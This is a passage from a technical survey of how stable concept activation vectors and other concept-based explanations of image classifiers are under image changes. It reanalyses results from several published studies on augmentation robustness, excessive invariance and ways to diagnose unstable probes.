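The researcher can apply the measure to a probe by setting negative concept scores to zero. A fall from 3.0 to 1.0 then gives 0.5, and a fall from 3.0 to −1.0 gives 0. An empty field whose score rises from −1.0 to 2.0 also gives 0, so the measure counts new false detections as well as horses the probe no longer detects.

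Goodfellow and colleagues used a fixed 1%, but Zaidi and colleagues chose a threshold by switching neurons off. The threshold had to be low enough that the active neurons alone preserved the network's robustness, and switching those neurons off had to reduce accuracy to chance. A probe already has a threshold at zero. The constant probe from the start of the section is active on every image, so restricting the test to images where the probe is active doesn't expose it, and the accuracy check is still necessary.

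Training a network on altered images can also teach it to recognise them for the wrong reason. Zaidi and colleagues trained networks on images in which only some categories appeared in altered form, for example blurred. When there were very few such categories, the networks recognised their altered images almost perfectly but mostly mistook altered images of other categories for those few. The networks had apparently learned to use the alteration itself as a clue. A probe could do the same if a researcher added noise only to the horse images in its training set. Even when images with and without horses are altered in the same way, a robustness score loses its diagnostic value if the probe was trained on the changes used to test it, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn.

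### Excessive invariance

Excessive invariance is the failure to respond to a change that alters the right answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named the problem in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, where a person sees a different object after the edit but the network's answer stays the same. In the more familiar kind of adversarial example, a tiny edit changes the network's answer even though a person still sees the same object.

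Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can also run backwards, from its final numbers to an image. Some of those numbers are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but produced exactly the class scores of the first. The network was competitive for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4% for the widely used ResNet18. They found the same kind of failure in an ordinary ResNet152 by searching for images with matching class scores.

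Any linear probe has this weakness because its score doesn't change when the activations move at right angles to the CAV. A layer with 100,352 activations has 100,351 such dimensions. If removing a horse from a picture moves the activations only within those dimensions, the probe will still classify the picture as containing a horse. The constructed pictures show that such failures exist but provide little evidence of how often ordinary edits cause them.

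Pushing a model towards stability can make the problem worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct original label for 87% of the test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the limit, people saw a new digit in most of them, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12%. It agreed with them on about 60% of automatically edited digits.

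The guarantee held, but it covered changes that alter the correct label. A probe test with the same flaw would give a "red" probe a higher score if its output stayed the same after a red image was converted to grayscale, even though the conversion removes the red.

Tramèr and colleagues also explain how an overly stable model can have high accuracy on ordinary test images. In their digit dataset, the number of bright pixels helps predict an "8" even under strong noise, although brightness is not what makes a digit an eight. Pasture can similarly help a probe predict "horse", and relying on it may make the probe more stable than relying on the finer details of the animal.

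In their experiments, training against larger pixel changes made models agree less often with people on the edited digits. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than a model with no such training. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, later found a better compromise by training on both kinds of adversarial example at once:

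| Digit classifier | Ordinary digits | Noise-like attacks | Edits that change the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Trained against noise-like attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Trained on both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The trade-off became milder but did not disappear, and each attack figure comes from only 100 images. Rauter and colleagues also found that the earlier algorithm often mislabeled its edited digits, so they asked ten people to label the training examples. This correction doesn't invalidate the 2020 agreement figures, which already used human judgments.

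Later work has found excessive invariance in other kinds of model. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that graph networks produced the same internal activations for inputs with different structures. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six vision-language models by blurring the part of each picture that the question was about. The blur left the predicted answer almost unchanged for 40 to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the test set.

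To see where the information was lost, Zhang took 83 such cases and trained linear probes on each model's image encoder, the part that processes the picture. The probes distinguished blurred from clear pictures with 72 to 79% accuracy, while the models' top answer changed in only 2 to 11% of the cases. Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe accuracy and reports a gap of at least 66 percentage points for every model. That exaggerates the contrast, because random guessing would give a probe 50% accuracy. Detecting blur is also easier than recovering the detail needed to answer the question. Still, in many cases the encoder's output reflected the blur even though the model's answer stayed the same.

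For one model, the questions least affected by the blur had a higher error rate than the most affected questions on one test set (10.5% against 0%), but a lower error rate on another (15% against 25%). A blurred picture may still support the original answer, so an unchanged answer is harder to judge after blurring than after object removal.

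## What the published tests found

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran the main published test of concept probes under image changes and found that the most stable probes were also the worst at detecting their concepts in ordinary photographs. They compared five kinds of probe, each in a flattened and a pooled form, and changed the images by flipping them horizontally, adding Gaussian noise, converting them to grayscale or giving them a random new background. They trained every probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, repeated the experiment five times and averaged the results over concepts.

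### Five ways to find a direction

All five methods produce a CAV from the same layer of the same ResNet50. They differ in what they look for in the activations.

- The classifier probe is the ordinary kind, trained with logistic regression.
- The pattern probe takes the average activations of the images with the concept and subtracts the average of those without it. Its threshold lies halfway between the average scores of the two groups.
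- The segmentation probe learns to reproduce the object's outline. At every grid position, training rewards a high value in the concept map if the object is there and a low value if it is not. This requires images in which someone has marked the object's pixels.
- The mixed probe is the average of a finished classifier CAV and a finished segmentation CAV, with equal weights.
- The joint probe comes from a single training run that pursues both goals at once, with 99% of the weight on the classifier's loss and 1% on the segmentation loss.

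Classifier probes and segmentation probes pick up different features. For "car", the classifier probes responded to wheels and stretches of road, while the segmentation probes responded to shiny metal across the car's whole body.

The comparison also includes a measure of where a probe finds its evidence. It uses only the positive values in the concept map:

segmentation score = positive contributions on the object / all positive contributions

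If the positive contributions add up to 4.0 and 1.0 of that falls on the horse, the score is 0.25. A map with the same positive value everywhere would have a score equal to the fraction of the image that the object covers, so the chance level depends on object size. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do not report that fraction.

The table gives their averages. Guessing would give 50% in both accuracy columns. The last four columns give R, the augmentation robustness score.

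| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Flip | Noise | Grayscale | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, flattened | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.938 |
| Joint, flattened | 81.5% | 54.4% | 0.147 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.961 |
| Mixed, flattened | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.992 | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.957 |
| Pattern, flattened | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.908 |
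| Segmentation, flattened | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Joint, pooled | 82.1% | 54.7% | 0.152 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.956 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| Pattern, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

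The standard deviations of R across repeats were at most 0.003, so the averages are reproducible. They do not measure how much R differs between concepts, and a method with a good average could still be unstable for "dog" or "boat".

Every probe did poorly when its object was pasted onto a new background. The flattened classifier probe was 32.9 percentage points better than guessing on ordinary images but only 5.1 points better on the edited ones, a loss of about 84% of its advantage. Even the best probe, the pooled segmentation probe, lost about half of its advantage. Some of this loss may come from the cutting and pasting itself.

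The segmentation scores are low too. In the best case, 77% of the positive evidence lay outside the object. Some of that evidence may still come from the object. An activation this deep in the network responds to an area much larger than its own grid cell, so a position next to the horse may be responding to the horse.

### Stable probes that detect little

Among both the flattened and the pooled probes, the segmentation probe had the highest R for all four changes. With a new background, the average cosine between the CAV and the activation change was 0.010 for the flattened segmentation probe and 0.062 for the flattened classifier probe. But the segmentation probe classified 63.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 82.9% for the classifier probe.

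The training method explains the stability well. Training penalizes a segmentation probe whenever its map activates outside the object, which favors probes that don't rely on surroundings such as pasture and road. Replacing those surroundings therefore changes little of what the probe uses.

The low accuracy has at least two possible causes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think that segmentation probes tend to rely on features such as textures, which spread evenly over an object but do not distinguish it well from other things. The other possible cause is object size. The probe learns to give low values to every position without the object, and its classification depends on the sum of the values over all positions. An image with a small horse therefore has nearly the same sum as an image with no horse. Pooling raised the accuracy by 9.5 points, but it remained well below that of the other pooled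 probes.

The pooled mixed probe looks like the best compromise in the table for detecting a concept. It tied for the highest accuracy, and only the segmentation probes had a higher hard accuracy or a higher R for new backgrounds.

Part of the mixed probe's higher R may be a side effect of averaging, though. If the flattened classifier and segmentation CAVs are perpendicular, the cosine between their normalized average and any activation change is the sum of their separate cosines with that change, divided by √2. For new backgrounds, the separate cosines have average sizes of 0.062 and 0.010, so the mixed probe's average must lie between 0.037 and 0.051. The published value is 0.043. The rise in R from 0.938 to 0.957 is therefore about what combining the classifier CAV with any unrelated, equally stable direction would give. The gain in hard accuracy, from 55.1% to 57.1%, is better evidence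 that the segmentation CAV contributes something useful.

### Why pattern probes did badly

The pattern probes had the lowest R for every change, in both forms, which seems to contradict other work. *ConEx* (2026), which builds heat maps from concepts, uses the same difference of averages as the pattern probes. It describes this method as more robust to perturbations than a trained classifier, citing Martin and Weller (2019). The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats Pahde and colleagues' finding that pattern CAVs capture the direction of a misleading feature better than classifier CAVs when the data are noisy.

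Pahde and colleagues tested whether noise in the training data pulls the CAV away from the true direction of a feature, whereas R measures how closely a finished CAV aligns with the change in activations when someone edits an image. A pattern CAV includes every feature whose average differs between the two groups of images, which can make it do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Suppose 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass. The difference of averages then contains almost the full effect of grass, and the one horse on a beach hardly alters it. Logistic regression can give that one image more influence, because a grass detector would get it wrong. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore suggest pattern probes for removing biases from a model, where the aim is to find everything associated with the concept. Picking up these associated features is a weakness when the aim is to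 detect the concept itself.

### Does R predict accuracy on new backgrounds?

If R is useful, probes with a higher R should tend to have a higher hard accuracy.

A rank correlation tests this by comparing two orderings. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations in the next table are calculated from the rounded averages above; Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do not report them.

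| Rank correlation | All ten probes | Without the two segmentation probes |
|---|---|---|
| Background R and hard accuracy | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Flip R and hard accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Noise R and hard accuracy | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Grayscale R and hard accuracy | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Background R and ordinary accuracy | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Background R has the highest correlation with hard accuracy, partly because both depend on images with replaced backgrounds. A probe that reacts strongly to bad cuts or odd lighting would do badly on both. The other three changes leave the background in place, and their R values still correlate with hard accuracy at 0.71 to 0.75. These correlations are more convincing evidence that R carries information about a probe's reliance on cues.

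But much of it depends on the segmentation probes, which have extreme values in almost every column. Without them, the three correlations fall to about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance with eight probes, and the correlation between background R and ordinary accuracy changes sign. One training method produced stable but inaccurate probes, while among the other eight, the more accurate probes tended to be slightly more stable, so the table does not show a general trade-off between accuracy and stability.

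The ten probes are also not independent, since each method appears twice and two of the methods combine two others. A stronger test would compute the correlation across the 148 concepts for one method. That would show whether the concepts with a low R are the ones for which the probe fails on new backgrounds, which can't be determined from the published averages.

### Pooling helps with flips more than with colour

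Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe pooling as particularly effective for invariance to their four changes, especially the flip. Consistent with this, pooling raised R for all five methods in the flip test and cut the classifier probe's average cosine from 0.011 to 0.005. Some of the gain in R comes from how it treats a mirrored image.

For grayscale, pooling lowered R for four of the five methods and raised it for the segmentation probe, from 0.991 to 0.993. The drops for the classifier and mixed probes (0.002 and 0.001) are within the variation between repeats. The joint and pattern probes had larger drops. The pattern probe's average cosine rose by about a third, from 0.025 to 0.033.

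The results for noise and new backgrounds fall in between. In both cases, R rose for four methods and fell for the joint probe, though the pattern probe's rise under noise, from 0.963 to 0.964, is too small to be meaningful. Pooling thus made the joint probe less stable under three of the four changes. The researchers found joint probes hard to train reliably for all concepts, which may partly explain this.

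The benefits of pooling are clearer outside the R columns. Accuracy and hard accuracy rose for all five methods, though hard accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 2.0 points. The segmentation score rose for four methods but fell slightly for the segmentation probe, from 0.231 to 0.225, so the researchers overstate the result a little when they say pooled probes consistently do better on this measure. They also found that pooled probes for "building" relied less on the upper corners of the picture.

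Pooling is a sensible default for a convolutional network because it improves accuracy with far fewer weights, but it does not make a probe robust to every change that preserves the concept.

### More training images do not always raise R

In a second experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues varied the number of training images with the concept from 10 to 250, and added an equal number of images without it. They used only concepts with at least 350 examples, enough for the largest training set and 100 test images. They again repeated everything five times.

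The classifier and segmentation probes became more accurate with more training images, and their R tended to rise. The pattern probes were accurate from the start but did not improve, and their R fell as the training set grew. The joint probes' R also fell, although their accuracy and segmentation scores stayed about the same.

The classifier and pattern probes produced nearly identical CAVs with 10 images but clearly different ones with 50. The extra images apparently help the classifier probe's logistic regression discard cues that do not always hold, while the pattern probe's difference of averages keeps them.

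The researchers attribute the fall in R to the similarity between CAVs for different concepts, measured as the average cosine over all pairs. This average rose with training set size for pattern and joint probes, the two methods whose R fell.

The ten probes trained on 50 images only partly fit this explanation. The rank correlation between similarity and background R, again calculated from the rounded averages, is −0.56. It is −0.89 without the one clear exception, the flattened segmentation probe. One probe can change the correlation this much because there are only ten.

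If the cosines keep their signs, the average can also understate how related the CAVs are. The classifier CAVs for "towel" and "toilet" have a cosine of 0.50, while those for "sky" and "toilet" have a cosine of −0.37. These values suggest a shared direction from outdoor scenes to indoor ones. Two concepts at opposite ends of that direction rely on the same cue, but their negative cosine lowers the average.

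Accidental detail in small training sets could be a simpler explanation for both the rising similarity and the falling R of pattern probes. With 10 images of each kind, the difference of averages contains a lot of detail specific to those photographs. This detail differs between concepts, which makes their CAVs less similar, and much of it may be unaffected by a flip or a new background, which keeps R high. As the training set grows, this detail averages out, leaving the real difference between the groups, including shared cues such as indoor scenery. R would then fall even though the probe had not become worse.

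The standardised shift could help decide between the two explanations, because accidental detail in a CAV hardly affects it. If the shift rises as the training set grows, the extra images have made the probe less stable in a way that matters to its users.

### Concept lists on damaged pictures

The other published tests examine models that use concepts, but not probes like those Lysnæs-Larsen's group trained. Uyterlinde and colleagues compared two concept bottleneck models on CIFAR100-C, a set of very small photographs with 15 kinds of damage. Both models start from written descriptions of concepts (613 for this dataset) instead of learning the concepts from example images. They use a vision-language model that places text and images in the same space.

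The older model activates a concept if the image and the text point in similar directions. The newer model works in a curved (hyperbolic) space, where every concept has a cone. An image that falls inside the cone activates the concept. General concepts such as "animal" have wide cones that contain the narrower cones of specific ones such as "dog".

The researchers used Jaccard similarity to compare the lists of active concepts before and after the damage. At the mildest of five levels, the older model's similarity dropped as low as 0.3 for some kinds of noise. The new model scored about 0.3 higher on average across all damage types, and at the strongest level it still averaged more than 0.7, about 0.35 above the older model. If both lists are equally long, a similarity of 0.3 means 46% of the concepts stay active, and 0.7 means 82% do.

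This difference is large, but it may overstate how well the new model tracks the content of a picture. A general concept with a wide cone can be active for most images and so appear in both lists regardless of the damage. Removing the most general fifth of the concepts, as Uyterlinde and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Matching the average list length of the two models doesn't solve it either, because a model could activate the same 20 concepts for every picture. The overlap between the lists for two unrelated, undamaged pictures would provide the missing chance level.

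The strongest damage may also have hidden some of the concepts. The researchers call level 3 the tipping point for accuracy, so beyond it the concept lists apparently stayed much the same while the class predictions got worse. If concepts were no longer visible, some of those lists perhaps should have changed.

The new model classified damaged pictures more accurately for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage. Uyterlinde and colleagues take this as confirmation that stable concepts and robust predictions go together. But they compared only two models, so the result shows only that one of them did better on both concept stability and robustness. They acknowledge that they only partly separated the effect of the curved space from that of the new activation rule.

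### Explanations that change length

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* tests explanations of why a network chose "teapot" over "vase". The network is VGG16, an older convolutional network, retrained on about 1,260 pictures of the two objects. For each picture, the method finds the most similar picture of the other class and lists the concepts that matter for only one of the two. In this paper, a "concept" is one of 512 channels in a layer, whether or not anyone can name what it responds to.

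The experiment counted the concepts in the explanation separately for four bands, from the concepts that contribute most to the prediction to those that contribute least. The median count was about 17 in the top band and about 100 in the bottom one. Paired t-tests then compared the counts before and after rotating the image by 10 degrees, rotating it by 180 degrees, or adding Gaussian noise.

Noise changed the length significantly in all four bands, while turning the picture upside down did so only in the bottom band. According to the paper's discussion, the small rotation had more noticeable effects than the upside-down turn, which shows that explanations can be robust to a large geometric change and still be sensitive to a slight one.

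That contrast is less impressive because both rotations had small effects compared with noise. The published p-values are consistent with a test on 615 pairs, one for each teapot picture. If the test did use 615 pairs, dividing each t-value by √615 gives the average change in standard deviations of the change. The result is 0.5 to 1.0 for noise, at most 0.23 for the 10-degree rotation and at most 0.15 for the 180-degree rotation.

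The paper also reports that noise made explanations shorter in its results section but longer in its discussion. The reported directions of the other significant changes indicate the order in which their tests subtract. If every test uses that order, the signs of the t-values for noise favour "longer". The results section also calls the 10-degree rotation in the top band not significant, although the table gives a p-value of 0.0000.

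Even with the direction settled, length would be a weak measure of stability. An explanation could lose all 17 of its concepts, gain 17 others and keep the same length. The paper acknowledges that it did not examine which concepts changed. Computing Jaccard similarity on the same lists would have revealed such a replacement without further experiments.

### Counting concepts or measuring movement

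*Interpretable but Fragile?* measures instability in several ways. It compares an ordinary ResNet50 classifier with a bottleneck model built on the same network, whose concepts are directions much like CAVs. All test images come from an image generator, which lets the researchers alter a picture by adding noise to the numbers the generator draws it from, or by adding or removing chosen concepts, such as a bird's markings.

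For each alteration, the researchers recorded how many concepts changed in the generator, how much the bottleneck model's concept scores changed, and how often each model's predicted class changed. The table shows the results for pictures of birds, averaged over five random sets of 200 images. The researchers included a picture only if both models agreed on the original version.

| Alteration | Concepts changed | Movement of the concept scores | Changed predictions, bottleneck | Changed predictions, ordinary |
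|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator noise, 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 31.4% | 27.1% |
| Generator noise, 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 46.6% | 42.2% |
| Generator noise, 0.3 | 2.14 | 3.26 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Generator noise, 0.5 | 3.15 | 4.08 | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Generator noise, 0.8 | 4.10 | 4.84 | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| 1 concept swapped | 1 | 1.87 | 45.0% | 42.7% |
| 2 concepts swapped | 2 | 2.57 | 60.9% | 58.4% |
| 5 concepts swapped | 5 | 3.61 | 80.1% | 77.7% |
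| 10 concepts swapped | 10 | 4.46 | 90.4% | 90.0% |

Changes in the model's predictions tracked how far the concept scores moved more closely than how many concepts changed. For example, the strongest noise changed only four concepts, but it moved the scores more than swapping ten concepts did and altered slightly more predictions. Across the nine alterations, the rank correlation with the bottleneck model's changed predictions, calculated from the table, is 0.98 for score movement and 0.90 for the number of changed concepts, so the number is also a fairly good guide.

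The comparison also unfairly favors score movement, since the bottleneck model computes its prediction from the same scores whose movement is measured, whereas separate classifiers count the changed concepts inside the generator. The result still supports measuring how far concept scores move as well as counting verdicts, because a prediction can depend on a movement that crosses no threshold.

The paper doesn't compare how far the concept scores move with how far apart the scores of different pictures are, so its claim that the scores are comparatively stable is hard to judge. A movement of 4.46 does not look small when the prediction also changes in 90% of cases.

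The bottleneck model changed more of its predictions than the other model in every row of the table, but after a correction for testing nine alterations, only the difference for five swapped concepts remained statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, neither model changed more than about 6% of its predictions, even with ten concepts swapped.

Which model was more stable also depended on the task and the network. With ten similar classes added to RIVAL-10, noise at a level of 0.3 changed 6.1% of the predictions of the bottleneck model based on ResNet50 and 8.0% of the ordinary classifier's. With DenseNet-161, it changed more of the bottleneck model's predictions than the ordinary classifier's, at about 10% and 6.7%. Showing that concept models are generally more or less stable would take many more comparisons.

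### A background test on a medical classifier

*CAMEO* (2026) applies background replacement to a network that diagnoses skin conditions. The test leaves the lesion's pixels unchanged and repaints the surrounding skin in different tones. A reliable model should give the same lesion nearly the same probability of melanoma on every tone, and a heat map of the areas that influence the prediction should stay on the lesion. For a comparison model, the heat map shifted onto the surrounding skin when the tone changed.

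The study also compared which kind of training made its model more robust. The model scored 0.810 on the background test when trained on images with repainted skin, and 0.792 when trained on images with altered lesions. On ordinary images, the versions were within 2 percentage points of each other. The gain is modest, and the version trained on repainted skin had an advantage because the background test resembles its training.

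### Why the numbers cannot be combined

The five studies tested different kinds of model and measured different things.

| Study | What it tested | Image changes | Measure of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues | Probes trained on a ResNet50 layer | Flip, noise, grayscale, new background | R |
| Uyterlinde and colleagues | Concepts from text in vision-language models | 15 kinds of damage | Overlap of concept lists |
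| *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* | Channels of VGG16 | Two rotations, noise | Length of the explanation |
| *Interpretable but Fragile?* | A bottleneck model and an ordinary classifier | Generator noise, swapped concepts | Changed predictions, movement of scores |
| *CAMEO* | A classifier of skin conditions | Repainted skin | Range of probabilities, similarity of heat maps |

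Most of the published tests added noise to the picture, and their results depend heavily on the measure used. The probes had R values of 0.963 to 0.991 under noise, while the older bottleneck model kept fewer than half of its concepts under some kinds of noise. These two results could describe equally stable concepts, even though the first looks almost perfect and the second looks like a serious failure. R leaves out how far the scores move, and a concept list can lose half its entries through small movements if most of its concepts were close to the threshold.

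The noise strength may also differ. CIFAR100-C has five fixed levels, while Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do not state the level they used. To compare the probes with the bottleneck models, researchers would need to run both on the same pictures with the same noise and report the decision change rate and the standardised shift for each.

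## Finding whether the network or the probe causes the instability

Suppose the scores of a "horse" probe fall when a researcher converts the test photographs to grayscale. For a linear probe, the change in the score is the dot product of the CAV and the change in the activations:

score change = v · Δz

The network determines how the activations move (Δz), and the probe determines how much each part of that movement counts (v). Either one can cause a large change.

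For example, take a layer with two activations, one for the shape of a horse and one for green, and a CAV of (0.8, 0.6). In one network, removing the colour from a photograph lowers the green activation from 2 to 0 and leaves the shape activation unchanged, so the score falls by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A probe with no weight on green would have avoided this fall. Now suppose another network is given a photograph of a horse with nothing green in it. Removing the colour lowers the shape activation by 1.5, because this network recognises horses poorly without colour, and the score again falls by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. In this network, the score of any probe that detects horses by their shape would have changed.

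### Describing the network or detecting horses

Whether the second fall is an error depends on the purpose of the probe. A researcher who wants to describe the network needs a score that follows what the network represents. If the network no longer represents the horse in grayscale photographs, the score should fall. A researcher who wants to find horses in an archive of old photographs needs the right answer for every picture, so the fall is an error whatever its cause.

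Augmentation robustness relies on the condition p(x) = p(T(x)), which depends on the images and the concept they show, such as horses, not on the network. It therefore fits the second purpose better than the first. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that if a model is only approximately stable under a change, a faithful explanation of it should be highly stable, but not perfectly so.

A researcher who wants to describe a given network can address the instability only by improving the probe, while one who wants to detect horses can also switch to another layer or network.

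### Retraining the probe on changed images

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues distinguish two ways a probe can fail. The activations may contain no linearly readable information about the concept, so the probe's accuracy is poor, or the probe may rely on a spurious cue, in which case its accuracy can be high. They did not retrain their probes on changed images, but their distinction suggests how to find the cause of an unstable score. If a new probe can learn the concept from the changed images, the activations still contain information about it.

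The diagnosis has four steps, assuming that people can still see the horses in the grayscale pictures:

1. Compare the network's own predictions for the original and grayscale photographs.
2. Convert the probe's training photographs to grayscale, both with and without horses.
3. Train a fresh probe on them, using the same layer and training method as before.
4. Test both probes on grayscale versions of photographs that neither probe has seen.

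For the first step, Crabbé and van der Schaar use the cosine between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 only if the lists are identical. The researcher should also look at the classes closest to the concept. For example, ImageNet has no class called "horse", but it has "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. A fall in the probability of "sorrel" would be a reason to suspect the network, but not proof, because the network may still represent a horse, with only its colour less certain.

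Unchanged predictions don't rule out the network as the cause either. They depend on all its features, and later layers can compensate for a change at the layer the probe reads. The first step is therefore only suggestive, and the retraining gives stronger evidence.

The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Result | First probe, colour | First probe, grayscale | Fresh probe, grayscale |
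|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy returns | 83% | 62% | 81% |
| Accuracy returns in part | 83% | 62% | 73% |
| Accuracy does not return | 83% | 62% | 63% |

In the top row, the layer still contains linearly readable information that separates the two groups, but the first probe missed it. In the bottom row, that information is either absent or not linearly readable. The middle row suggests that both the network and the probe contribute. With 200 test photographs, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the difference between 83% and 81% is too small to interpret. The researcher should repeat the procedure with different training photographs before interpreting a result like the middle one.

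### If the accuracy returns

The first probe's direction may still work. Suppose horses scored about +1 and other photographs about −1, and grayscale conversion lowers every score by 1.5. The horses now score −0.5 and the rest −2.5, so the probe classifies everything as "absent", although its direction separates the groups as well as before. To check for this, the researcher keeps the CAV and refits only the bias on the grayscale training photographs. If this restores accuracy, the threshold was the problem.

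If a probe trained on colour photographs fails to detect horses in grayscale ones, but a fresh probe trained on grayscale succeeds, the researcher can train a third probe on both kinds together. If the third probe matches the first on colour photographs and the fresh one on grayscale, a single direction works for both, and the first probe didn't find it. If the third probe does clearly worse, the network may represent horses differently in the two kinds of photograph, so that no single linear probe handles both well. The instability would then come partly from the network, even though it keeps the information in both cases.

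The fresh probe may also rely on a new cue, such as the texture of the grass, so it needs the tests with new backgrounds and removed objects too.

### If the accuracy does not return

The network may lose information about the horse when colour is removed, or the first probe may have been detecting green pasture instead of horses. If the probe's 83% came from pasture, grayscale conversion removed that cue, and the fresh probe's 63% shows how little else was linearly readable at that layer, with or without colour. Testing the first probe on colour photographs with new backgrounds helps to decide between these explanations. If it does well, it was probably detecting the animal.

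The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Besides ordinary CAVs, Crabbé and van der Schaar test concept activation regions (CARs), which use a classifier with a curved boundary. If a CAR trained on the grayscale photographs reaches 80% on new ones, the information is still present but no longer lies along one direction. This helps describe the network, although it doesn't make the linear probe more useful.

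Finally, 50 photographs of each kind may be too few to train the probe. An easy way to test this is to add more photographs or switch to a pooled probe, which has far fewer weights to learn. It is too early to conclude that the network has lost a concept if accuracy is still rising as photographs are added.

### Layers that guarantee a stable verdict

Crabbé and van der Schaar give a condition under which a concept probe can't be unstable. If a layer has exactly the same activations for the original and the changed image, any classifier that reads those activations must give both the same verdict:

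if f(T(x)) = f(x), then probe(f(T(x))) = probe(f(x))

They call such a layer invariant. The guarantee doesn't cover probes on equivariant layers, where a shifted shoe produces a shifted pattern of activations.

To test this, they needed networks whose predictions stay exactly the same under a change. One was a small convolutional network for 28 by 28 pixel pictures of clothing. They added a 10-pixel black border to each picture so that shifting it didn't cut off the garment, and designed the network to ignore such shifts. They trained probes for "top" and "shoe" on 200 examples, at a convolutional layer and at a layer after the network averages over all positions. They ran similar comparisons with heartbeat recordings shifted in time and with three-dimensional objects whose points they reordered.

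The probes' verdicts were invariant only at the invariant layers. At the equivariant layers, some verdicts changed even though the network's predictions didn't. The probe is clearly at fault in these cases, because the equivariant layer still contains the same pattern in a different position. The size of the layer helps explain the failure. In the clothing network, the equivariant layer has 128 channels on a 48 by 48 grid, or 294,912 activations, and 200 examples are too few to train a flattened probe to recognize a shoe at every position.

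The guarantee covers only stability. At a shift-invariant layer, even a probe with random weights makes the same predictions when an image is shifted, so a shift test there can't distinguish a good probe from a bad one.

It also doesn't extend to networks that are only nearly invariant, as most image networks are under most changes. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the averaging step in some of their networks with flattening and trained them on randomly shifted data. The predictions became almost invariant, but heat maps of the important inputs often did not move with the input. In another network, the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the gradients, which many heat-map methods use, stopped moving with the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn that an explanation method that is robust on an invariant model may not be robust on a nearly invariant one.

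Their strongest evidence for this warning comes from heat maps, not concept probes. Heat maps often depend on how steeply the output changes with each pixel, and two inputs can have nearly equal outputs but very different slopes. A concept score doesn't depend on slopes, so it may be less fragile. The advice to measure stability on the actual network, rather than infer it from the network's predictions, still applies to probes.

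### Choosing a layer

The guarantee is one reason to probe late layers, where a network has often averaged over positions. Accuracy is another, since concepts tend to become easier to separate linearly with depth. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got mixed results at late layers when they measured how often a small step along the "dog" CAV raised the probability of each ImageNet class. At the layer they used, it did so about 70% of the time for dog breeds, compared with the 50% they expected for unrelated classes. At several other late layers, the dog breeds did not stand out clearly. They think this is because the CAVs were poorly aligned, not because the layers lacked linearly readable information.

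A result at one layer may not hold at another. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding the first to the activations at an earlier layer has the same effect as adding the second at a later one. They conclude that CAVs at different layers cannot be consistent, and recommend training CAVs at several layers. Two "horse" probes at different layers may therefore represent somewhat different things, and one can be stable when the other isn't.

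Repeating the retraining diagnosis at several layers shows the layer where the instability begins. Suppose a fresh probe reaches 80% on grayscale photographs at a middle layer but only 63% near the end. Then the network represents the horses, or something that accompanies them, at the middle layer and later discards that information or makes it harder to read. A researcher can use the middle layer to detect horses but should report both results when describing the network.

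In an ordinary feed-forward network, later layers compute their activations entirely from those of the earlier layer, so they can't recover information that it has lost. If a probe's accuracy is low at the earlier layer but high at a later one, the information was already in the earlier layer in a less readable form.

### Why pooling removes location

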